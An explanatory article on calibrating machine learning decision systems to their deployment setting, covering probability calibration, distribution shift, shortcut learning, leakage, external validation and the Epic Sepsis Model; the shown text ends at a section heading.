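# Can machine decisions be safely deployed without calibration to the setting where they are used?

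## What does it mean to calibrate a decision system to its setting?

Machine decision systems are programs that take in data about a case and return a judgement that people or other machines act on. Banks use them to approve loans, hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse, and post offices use them to read addresses. Most modern systems use machine learning, which means the program derives its rule from past cases with recorded outcomes instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Those cases come from particular places and times, such as three hospitals, or one bank's customers in the 1990s. The people the system is later used on usually come from somewhere else, or at least from a later year.

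Domain-specific calibration means adjusting a system to the setting where it is used, with data from that setting. People use "calibration" for several kinds of adjustment that have little in common, and whether anyone can safely rely on a system without it depends a good deal on which kind is meant.

### From a score to an alert

A hospital might want a warning when a patient is likely to need intensive care within a day. The developer (whoever builds the system) gathers several years of patient records showing pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, and whether the patient ended up in intensive care. These records are the training data. A learning procedure turns them into a model, a formula, sometimes very long, that converts a new patient's measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The hospital also needs a decision threshold, the score above which the system pages a nurse. If the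 threshold is 0.30, the system pages a nurse for a patient who scores 0.31 but not for one who scores 0.29.

The score can be good or bad in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who will need intensive care above those who won't. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Probability calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the patients who score 0.20 should go on to intensive care. A system can have one without the other. Halving every score in a well-calibrated system leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but makes every probability half of what it should be.

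Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe an earlier test of two British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients. Framingham was slightly better at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated their risk. At the usual 20% threshold for intervention, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. A health service that looked only at the AUROC would not have known that choosing Framingham would nearly double the number of men it treated.

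Many researchers look only at the AUROC, or at least report little else. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, states that studies of machine learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### What a random split guarantees

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases from the same source as its training data, which is called internal validation. They shuffle a set of records, set aside perhaps a fifth as a test set, train the model on the rest, and then measure its errors on the test set. Holding cases back helps catch overfitting, since a flexible enough model can fit accidental patterns in its training data and perform very well on that data but poorly on cases that lack those patterns.

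This routine gives a precise guarantee only if the test cases and all future cases are random draws from one source and the developer has not used the test set to choose the model. Under those conditions, the error rate *e* on *n* test cases is an unbiased estimate of the future error rate, with a standard error of √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). For an error rate of 10%, the standard error is just under one percentage point with 1,000 cases and 0.3 points with 10,000. If the future patients are at another hospital, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate for the original source of patients, when that hospital needs the error rate for its own.

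*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006), a well-known critique by the statistician David Hand, centres on the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Hand observed that the standard framework always makes this assumption, and he suspected that it is more often false than true. A mismatch between the two distributions is called distribution shift, and it has several causes, such as a different mix of patients or a different brand of scanner.

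Testing a model on a random split of its data will rarely reveal a mismatch between the average predicted risk and the overall event rate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the two match almost automatically at internal validation, because both parts of the data share the same event rate. Comparing them becomes informative only at external validation, which uses data from a place or source that played no part in development. They write that a mismatch is frequent there.

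### Four jobs and a test

In its narrowest sense, calibration means correcting probabilities. If only 10% of local patients who score around 0.20 go on to intensive care, the correction changes 0.20 to 0.10 and adjusts other scores to match their observed rates. The simplest version changes only the model's intercept, which moves all the estimates up or down together. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

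Choosing a threshold changes which patients the nurse visits but not their scores. If a false alarm carries a loss of *a* and a missed patient a loss of *b*, the textbook rule for minimizing expected loss is to alert whenever the probability is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore set the threshold at 0.10. The rule relies on accurate probabilities, so a threshold that made sense on accurate scores can be badly wrong on inflated ones, as with the 206 men per thousand.

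In practice, costs are seldom the only consideration in setting a threshold. Ross Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, explained in *Comment* (Gayler, 2006) that lenders need direct control over the share of applications they decline, because that share determines the staff's workload and the trade-off between profit and volume of business. A lender may therefore move its threshold in a busy month even if neither the model nor the applicants have changed. A hospital with fewer nurses at night has much the same reason to move its threshold.

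Refitting goes further and re-estimates the weights inside the model on local data. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had the disease. Other researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The model's estimates there were too high and too spread out, even though more of the patients, 44%, had the disease. Re-estimating the weights on the Innsbruck patients improved the agreement between estimates and outcomes. Refitting needs a lot of data, because a clinic with only a few hundred cases may produce a model that fits chance patterns in them.

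Fitting a system to local procedures happens largely outside the software. It includes deciding who receives the page, what that person should do, and what the system's terms mean on site. Hand mentions that lenders commonly define default as three months of arrears, but that four months might be more useful if the economy changed. A model trained on the old definition would then keep predicting an event the bank no longer cares about. Data entry causes similar problems. Gayler notes that lenders build their computer systems to process loans, with statistical modelling as an afterthought, and may change those systems at any time. In the hospital example, "needed intensive care" in the training records means "was admitted to intensive care under the rules and bed numbers of those hospitals", and correcting the probabilities will not reveal this.

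Local validation differs from all of these because it doesn't change the system. The deployer, meaning the body that uses the system, runs it on its own cases and compares the scores with what happened. This may show that no adjustment is necessary. A deployer can also adjust a system locally without ever checking whether the adjustment helped. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* separates testing from adjustment. It examines how well calibrated the probabilities were from MUST-Plus, a model already in use in the Mount Sinai Health System, and whether calibration had changed for particular groups of patients since deployment. It also separately measures how a recalibrated version would perform.

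### The same alert in two places

A small calculation, which requires three more terms, shows why a system can need adjusting even if nothing in it is broken. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which for a nurse with a pager is the share of alerts that are real.

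Suppose the intensive care alert has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 each. The hospital first uses it in a unit for very sick patients, 20% of whom will need intensive care, and then extends it to a general ward, where 2% will.

| Per 1,000 patients | Unit with 20% positive | Ward with 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will need intensive care | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
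| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

In general, with prevalence standing for the share of cases that are positive:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the unit, more than two in three alerts are real, but on the ward fewer than one in six are. A ward nurse who answers that many false alerts may well stop hurrying. The model and the threshold are the same in both places, and a brochure that gave only sensitivity and specificity would be accurate for both.

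Correcting the probabilities would mean that flagged ward patients were assigned an average risk of about 16% instead of 69%, but it would not make the alert any better at finding the right patients. To get back to 69% on the ward while still catching 18 of the 20, the specificity would have to rise from 0.90 to about 0.992. Changing the threshold could achieve that only if the model discriminates far better than it needed to in the unit. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more of the 20. The hospital has to decide whether false alerts or missed patients are more tolerable, and it needs its own prevalence figure to do so.

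The calculation is also optimistic, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. The ward's patients may well be ill in different and less obvious ways, which would change both figures.

### Did the techniques grow up apart from use?

A common explanation for all this adjusting is that researchers developed the techniques on collected datasets for other researchers, and nobody involved had to live with the decisions. There is a fair amount of truth in this.

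Hand took a random sample of ten benchmark datasets and looked up the lowest published error rate for each. He compared these with the error rates of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that amounts to a weighted sum with a cut-off, and of always guessing the most common class. The old method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over guessing. Hand argued that the newer methods' further improvement came from fine details of the data, which are the least likely to hold in another place or time.

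His example came from personal loans made by a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He built a linear rule and a more elaborate tree model (a branching series of questions) on every second borrower among the first 5,000, then applied both to later borrowers. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans had a two-year term, so by the time the bank could know how all of the first 5,000 had turned out, it was already dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer. The tree therefore lost its advantage at about the time the bank could first have used it.

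Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, read the table of ten datasets differently. In six of the ten, the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one, and in one case nearly six times as many. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, remarked that if a zip code reader makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. That seems right for zip codes, and Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed. He added that handwritten zip codes are probably a fairly static problem, and that drifting populations may cause more trouble in credit and fraud than in science and engineering.

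Friedman held that getting representative training data generally matters more than the choice of method, and Hand fully agreed. Friedman also thought that academics tend to overlook unrepresentative data while most practitioners probably know about it, which suggests that the history has an academic strand and a practitioner strand.

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Kiri Wagstaff (2012) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. Of these, 148 reported experiments, but only one interpreted its results in terms of the field that the data came from. She complained that researchers had sought the best classifier for irises and mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology, and that they compared accuracies as though a percentage point meant the same everywhere. An accuracy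 of 80% might be enough for classifying irises, but 99% may be too low for a mushroom that someone intends to eat. She objected to the AUROC for a similar reason, because it summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that no user would choose.

One in 148 is startling, but it covers one conference in one year and describes what researchers published, which may differ from what they did. Wagstaff noted that even researchers who had worked with experts gave the interpretation little space, because reviewers did not ask for it. And only 34 of the 148 papers relied entirely on synthetic data or on the standard archive of datasets she was criticising.

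Credit scoring was an applied trade from early on. Kiviat (2019) recounts how David Durand, a doctoral student, used discriminant analysis on instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies in a 1941 report, five years after the method appeared. Poon (2017) cautions that the report's influence on later systems is unclear. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company now known as FICO in 1956 and designed scoring models for lenders, in effect selling calibration to the setting. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, they made each model for a particular business and its customers, and a bank's model was no use to a department store, whose customers were statistically different.

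According to Gayler, a credit model's oldest data are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and the model may stay in use for three years or more. He attributes much of a modeller's value to anticipating how applicants and procedures might change, and to building models that will still work if they do. Academics regularly proposed newer techniques to the industry, which rarely adopted them.

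A forerunner of today's systems, a neural network cheque reader from AT&T Labs, had from the start a threshold chosen to suit the customer and a procedure for doubtful cases. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) describes the reader, which was already in commercial service, and *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) puts its volume at several million cheques per day. LeCun reports that, on the bank's terms, automation would pay once the system read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and passed the other half to human operators. The team trained the whole system on images of complete cheques labelled with the correct amount, so that it learned the task the bank wanted done, and tested it on representative mixtures of business and personal cheques.

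Companies now build most prominent models, but they can still be far from the settings where those models are used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a hand-picked list from the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes over 90% of the notable models of 2025 to companies and only one to academia. Fair and Isaac built each early scorecard for one client, but in 1989 their company released a "universal" score that any lender could buy. A commercial developer today may likewise sell one model to thousands of deployers whose cases it has never seen. A hospital that uses such a model without testing it first is in much the same position as a department store using a bank's scorecard.

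## Why do laboratory results often fail to carry over?

A test on held-out cases measures a model's errors in one population. Let *x* stand for everything the system records about a case, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient goes on to need intensive care and 0 otherwise. P(*x*, *y*) is how often each combination of record and outcome occurs in that population. There are two ways to split it:

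P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

The bar means "given", so P(*y* | *x*) is the risk among patients with a particular record, which the score estimates. P(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of records among patients with the same outcome, such as those who ended up in intensive care.

Any of these terms can differ at a new site, which explains many disappointing results but not all. Some models rely on features that don't help prediction elsewhere, some training procedures don't determine how the model will behave elsewhere, and some laboratory scores were wrong even for the laboratory setting.

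### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. A second hospital might have older patients, but a 75-year-old with given readings runs the same risk in both places. If the model estimates risk correctly for every kind of patient, its probabilities remain correct. Its AUROC can still change, because AUROC depends on how much the patients differ from one another, and a ward full of frail 80-year-olds is hard for any model to rank. But a model is usually accurate only for the kinds of patients that were common in its training data. If it was trained mostly on 40-year-olds, it may be badly wrong about 80-year-olds, which makes both its ranking and its probabilities worse.

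In label shift, P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Influenza is commoner in January than in July, but a patient who has it looks much the same in either month. The earlier example of the intensive care alert that moved to a general ward was a label shift, since its sensitivity and specificity held. The AUROC survives, because positive cases look the same as before and so do negative ones. The probabilities are all wrong, but by a factor that anyone can work out from the two prevalences. With odds defined as *p*/(1 − *p*):

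new odds for a patient = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

When prevalence falls from 20% in the unit to 2% on the ward, the prevalence odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0204, so every patient's odds fall to 8.2% of what they were. A patient whose score of 0.50 was correct in the unit has a risk of about 7.5% on the ward.

In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes. Suppose the second hospital opens a step-down ward, which takes some patients who would previously have gone to intensive care with the same readings. The old probabilities are now too high. Whether the ranking is still correct depends on which patients the new ward takes. If it halves everyone's chance of intensive care, the order stays the same. If it takes only heart patients, their scores are now too high relative to everyone else's, and no adjustment based on the score alone can correct the ranking.

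The names for these kinds of change overlap a little. When prevalence changes and P(*x* | *y*) doesn't, P(*y* | *x*) must also change. It is therefore more exact to define each kind by the part that stays fixed, although parts rarely stay exactly fixed at real sites.

In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a model to predict which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They developed it on 302 patients in Nanjing and tested it on 122 patients at another hospital in the same province. The model ranked patients by risk almost as well at the second hospital (AUROC 0.892) as on the internal test cases (0.896), but its probabilities were inaccurate there. It predicted about 29 cases where 18 occurred. Its calibration slope was 0.304, where 1 means the predictions are spread out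 correctly and lower values mean they are too extreme.

Comparing prevalence would not have revealed a problem, because 15.2% of patients in Nanjing and 14.8% at the second hospital had the outcome. But 24% of the second hospital's patients had a gene mutation that was among the model's most influential inputs, compared with 8% of the training patients. The second hospital had also typically followed its patients for 16 months, compared with 33 months or more in Nanjing. Tan and colleagues counted the outcome at any time during follow-up, so a patient with the same record had less time to reach it at the second hospital. This difference in follow-up produced a concept shift. The effects of higher-risk patients and shorter follow-up may have cancelled out in the overall rate, but with only 18 cases this is no more than a plausible explanation.

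He, Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Comparative screening performance and multicenter validation of novel inflammatory biomarkers*, built a model to identify hospital patients with diabetic foot ulcers. Its AUROC was 0.84 at the hospital in Dujiangyan where they built it, but 0.61 at a hospital in Fuling. Prevalence was also twice as high in Fuling (34.0%, compared with 16.7%), but a pure label shift, in which only prevalence changes, would have left the AUROC at 0.84. They recommend local recalibration before anyone uses the model. If that means only correcting the probabilities, the AUROC in Fuling will stay at 0.61. To raise it, the hospital would at least have to refit the model.

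One of the model's inputs was smoking history, which the Dujiangyan records showed for 32% of patients with ulcers and 2% of the others. Only 69 of the 962 patients had a recorded smoking history, which seems very few for a group that was 54% men. Perhaps the staff asked about smoking more carefully when a patient had an ulcer. If so, the input partly reflected a local note-taking habit that the staff in Fuling had no reason to share.

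### A network that could identify the hospital

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the outcome in the training data but has little to do with what its users care about. The best-known medical example involves chest X-rays.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept a fifth of the patients at those two hospitals for testing. None of the three networks had any Indiana images to train on. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

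| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals has an AUROC of 0.733 on one and 0.805 on the other, but 0.931 on the two together. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. The AUROC measures how often a network scores a positive image above a negative one, across all such pairs. By a rough calculation from those prevalences, nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set had a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH. A network can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues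 ranked every image solely by its hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression may explain this.

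They then tested the explanation by training the network on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The often-cited fall from 0.931 to 0.815 somewhat overstates how much performance the network lost at a new hospital. In Indiana it ranked patients about as well as it did within Mount Sinai, and better than it did within the NIH. The 0.931 was misleading because it partly reflected the network's ability to tell one hospital's X-rays from another's, which radiologists don't need help with. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Part of the gap in prevalence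 came from labelling, since the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished inpatient images from emergency department images in all 6,254 test cases. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the inpatient images showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency ones. A model trained entirely on one hospital's patients could therefore learn to predict pneumonia from the scanner used, and the hospital might notice only when it bought new scanners.

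Some shortcuts would even pass external validation. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that detects tubes would do well at every hospital that uses them, but would miss emergency patients who haven't had one inserted yet. External data can't reveal the mistake if doctors everywhere follow the same practice. Testers have to establish when in a patient's care the system will run, and test it on records from that point.

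### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained repeatedly on the same data often fail in different ways. This wouldn't be expected if the failures came only from a shortcut that predicts the outcome in the training data, since retraining should then produce the same failure. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The test score can't distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets is arbitrary.

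An epidemic is a simple example. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of *D* days. Early in the outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. The early case counts determine this difference, but not β and *D* separately. Suppose the difference is 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.2 with *D* = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.6 with *D* = 2. In the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. Both versions would pass a test against held-out days from the same early weeks.

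Neural networks have millions of such adjustable quantities. Training starts them at random values, which are determined by a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times and changed only the seed. The 50 copies performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A much larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, still showed the effect.

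The medical version used a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. The AUROC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration curves for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different curves for the new one. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but the team tested for the effect of the small sample and concluded that it probably didn't explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

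Simple models have this problem too. The same researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a score fits about equally well whichever variant from a cluster it includes. Each score used a different selection. All of them did about equally well on British test subjects, but their results varied far more on subjects the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so picking the best score on the British data would have been close to picking at random for the non-British subjects.

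A good external validation is evidence about the particular copy of the model that the researchers tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data with the same code and to the same test score, the new copy may behave differently at the hospital where the old one worked well. A bad result at one site also doesn't necessarily show that the whole approach fails, since another copy might do better there. In either case, somebody has to test the copy that the hospital will use.

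### Scores that were wrong at home

Sometimes a model does worse at a new site, even though the patients are no different, because its original score was too high. The usual cause of an inflated score is leakage, which happens when information the model could not have in real use gets into its training or testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed leakage across the sciences. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sorts it into three groups. Developers may fail to keep the training and test sets apart, for instance by leaving duplicate images in both, or by using all the data to choose the model's inputs before splitting the data. They may use an input that reveals the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis.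 Or they may test on a population other than the one they make claims about. Under this third definition, even testing on a clean random split counts as leakage if developers present the score as evidence about another hospital.

The journal article counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 the list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The survey started from papers that report errors, so neither total gives the share of all research that has leaks. The reviews behind the totals found very different rates. One in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan described the count in their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. That seems right, since few leaks are visible in a methods section.

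Kapoor and Narayanan also reran some of the affected work. Several prominent papers had reported that complex machine learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They found leakage in all of the papers they examined, and once they corrected it, the complex models were not substantively better. Hand found something similar when he compared new classifiers with a method from 1936, but in the civil war papers much of the reported advantage came from leakage.

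A deployer can easily mistake leakage for shift. If the published AUROC is 0.95 and the hospital measures 0.75, its analysts may look for something unusual about their patients and recalibrate. But the model's AUROC may have been 0.75 all along, with leakage inflating the published figure, so there would be no lost performance to recover. Tan and colleagues guarded against leakage by excluding in advance every input that became available only after the iodine treatment began, which may be part of why their AUROC held up so well.

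### How much do models usually lose?

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) come closest to a base rate in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. According to a trade press report, AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, they reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms that read medical images and had results from both internal and external data. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the external data, and 24% did substantially worse. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* gives the same two percentages and sets the threshold for a substantial loss at 10%.

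More than half of the algorithms lost some performance but stayed on the right side of that threshold, and up to a fifth lost none or improved, so performance normally drops but does not normally collapse. The true picture is probably somewhat worse, because these algorithms had all been tested elsewhere and published, and developers have less reason to write up a very poor external result.

More recent reviews suggest that the average matters less than the spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 in 20 studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in nine studies with external validation. Because the two groups were different studies of different models, the two-point difference does not show how much any one model's sensitivity fell in a new setting. For the externally validated group,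 the 95% prediction interval, which is the range where the sensitivity of one further similar study would be expected to fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. A hospital about to install a system is in the position of that further study, so the pooled 0.90 gives it little assurance that the system will work well there.

Another review from 2026, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, compares internal and external results for the same models. The accuracy of a model based on brain scans rose from 96.4% internally to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, while that of a model based on electrical brain activity fell from 92.5% to 90.2%. A speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from groups absent from its training data. The worst case was a model based on movement and handwriting, which had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82% in internal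 tests. When its developers left one language out of the training data and tested on that language, it scored between 38% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Speech and handwriting unsurprisingly depend on where people grew up, but a dozen or so models are too few to establish a rule.

Probabilities vary at least as much. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) is a narrative review of calibration results for models of chronic disease. It includes no formal check on the quality of the studies, so it is better for examples than for averages. In one study, models that predicted readmission at 38 Japanese hospitals had calibration slopes between 0.88 and 1.05 on later patients, which many hospitals would accept without adjustment. In another, two models predicted emergency visits by Colombian patients. One had a slope of 1.2 and the other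 12.23, meaning that the second model's predictions were bunched far too closely together. Both models used the same data, so the choice of method can matter as much as the change of place.

The sharpest recent drop in performance is also among the hardest to interpret. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five kinds of model to recognise chronic kidney disease, using a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 test patients. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about what guessing would give. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from at most 0.022 on the Vellore test set to between 0.68 and 0.76 in Boston.

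Eniolade warns against reading much into this. The Boston data are a demonstration sample that its publishers released for practising with software. The sample includes only 23 patients with kidney disease and lacks seven of the models' 24 inputs. Eniolade filled those in with typical values from Vellore, so they carried no information about any individual in Boston. Eniolade presents the results as a numerical illustration of a shift, not as an estimate of how the models would perform in any clinic.

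Eniolade's study needs care even as an illustration. Eniolade attributes the bad probabilities most directly to the difference in prevalence, which was 62.5% in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston. But if the models had merely carried over the Vellore prevalence, their predictions would have been too high by about 0.39 on average. A gap of 0.76 would result from predicting kidney disease with certainty for every Boston patient, since 76% of them did not have it. The models seem to have done nearly that. This would also help explain the AUROCs, because a model that gives almost everyone the same score can't rank them. Eniolade decided which Boston patients had kidney disease with a formula based on creatinine, a blood measurement that was also one of the models' inputs, so simply sorting the patients by creatinine should have worked quite well. The models' failure therefore suggests a fault in how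 they used the new data as well as a difference between the patients.

The perfect scores in Vellore are as suspect as the bad ones in Boston. Five quite different methods all ranked every ill patient above every healthy one, and Eniolade concludes that the dataset poses no realistic challenge. A deployer who sees an AUROC of 1.00 should probably ask how the developer chose the healthy patients.

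### What unlabelled records cannot settle

A hospital would like to learn all this before relying on a system, preferably without waiting months for outcomes. It has plenty of unlabelled data, meaning records of its own patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Whether these records are enough depends on what the hospital is willing to assume.

Take the intensive care alert again, with its sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. On the general ward it flagged 116 of every 1,000 patients. If the hospital assumes a pure label shift, it can work out the prevalence from the alerts alone:

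prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02

That is the correct answer, and the hospital got it without following up any patients. But a second ward could have exactly the same 1,000 records, and therefore the same 116 alerts, with 100 patients who will need intensive care. The alert catches 80 of them and raises 36 false alarms, so its sensitivity there is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.96. The formula still gives 2%, but the true rate is 10%. The hospital cannot tell from the records which of the two wards it has.

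The argument applies to every method. Two hospitals could have identical patient records, but the patients who need intensive care in the first could be the ones who don't need it in the second, and vice versa. A method that has only the original training data and the unlabelled records would produce the same model for both hospitals, because it would receive the same information. That model would be wrong in the second hospital about every patient it got right in the first. Its two error rates would add up to 100%, so it would be wrong at least half the time in one of the hospitals. More unlabelled records would not change this.

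Real hospitals don't differ in such a contrived way, but ruling such cases out requires an assumption about the world. One such assumption is covariate shift, which holds that patients with the same record run the same risk at both hospitals. Under this assumption, a developer can weight each training case by P(*x*) at the new site divided by P(*x*) at the old one, so that cases resembling the new hospital's patients count more. This works if every kind of patient at the new site also appears in the training data, which the developer can roughly check using unlabelled records. Testing whether the risks are the same requires data on outcomes.

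The hospital could find out which of the two wards it has by checking whether 18 or 80 of the 116 flagged patients needed intensive care. To learn how many patients the alert misses, it would also have to follow up at least some of the other 884.

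## What happened when one sepsis model went into hundreds of hospitals?

The intensive care alert in the earlier examples is invented, but hundreds of American hospitals use a similar one. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of the condition. Every customer received the same formula. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can refit to their own records, and this version has done much better in independent tests. Epic also changed several other things at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to local calibration alone.

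### One formula for every customer

Version 1 was a logistic regression that added up weighted measurements and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. A hospital could choose its own alert threshold, but the weights stayed as Epic had set them.

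Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts added little, because the doctors had already given antibiotics in good time. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, picked out a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

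Epic objected to the choice of threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher one for attending physicians and nurses, to reduce false positives. At a threshold of 6, the model caught a third of cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false positives but also caught fewer cases, and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.63.

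### What Epic and Michigan meant by sepsis

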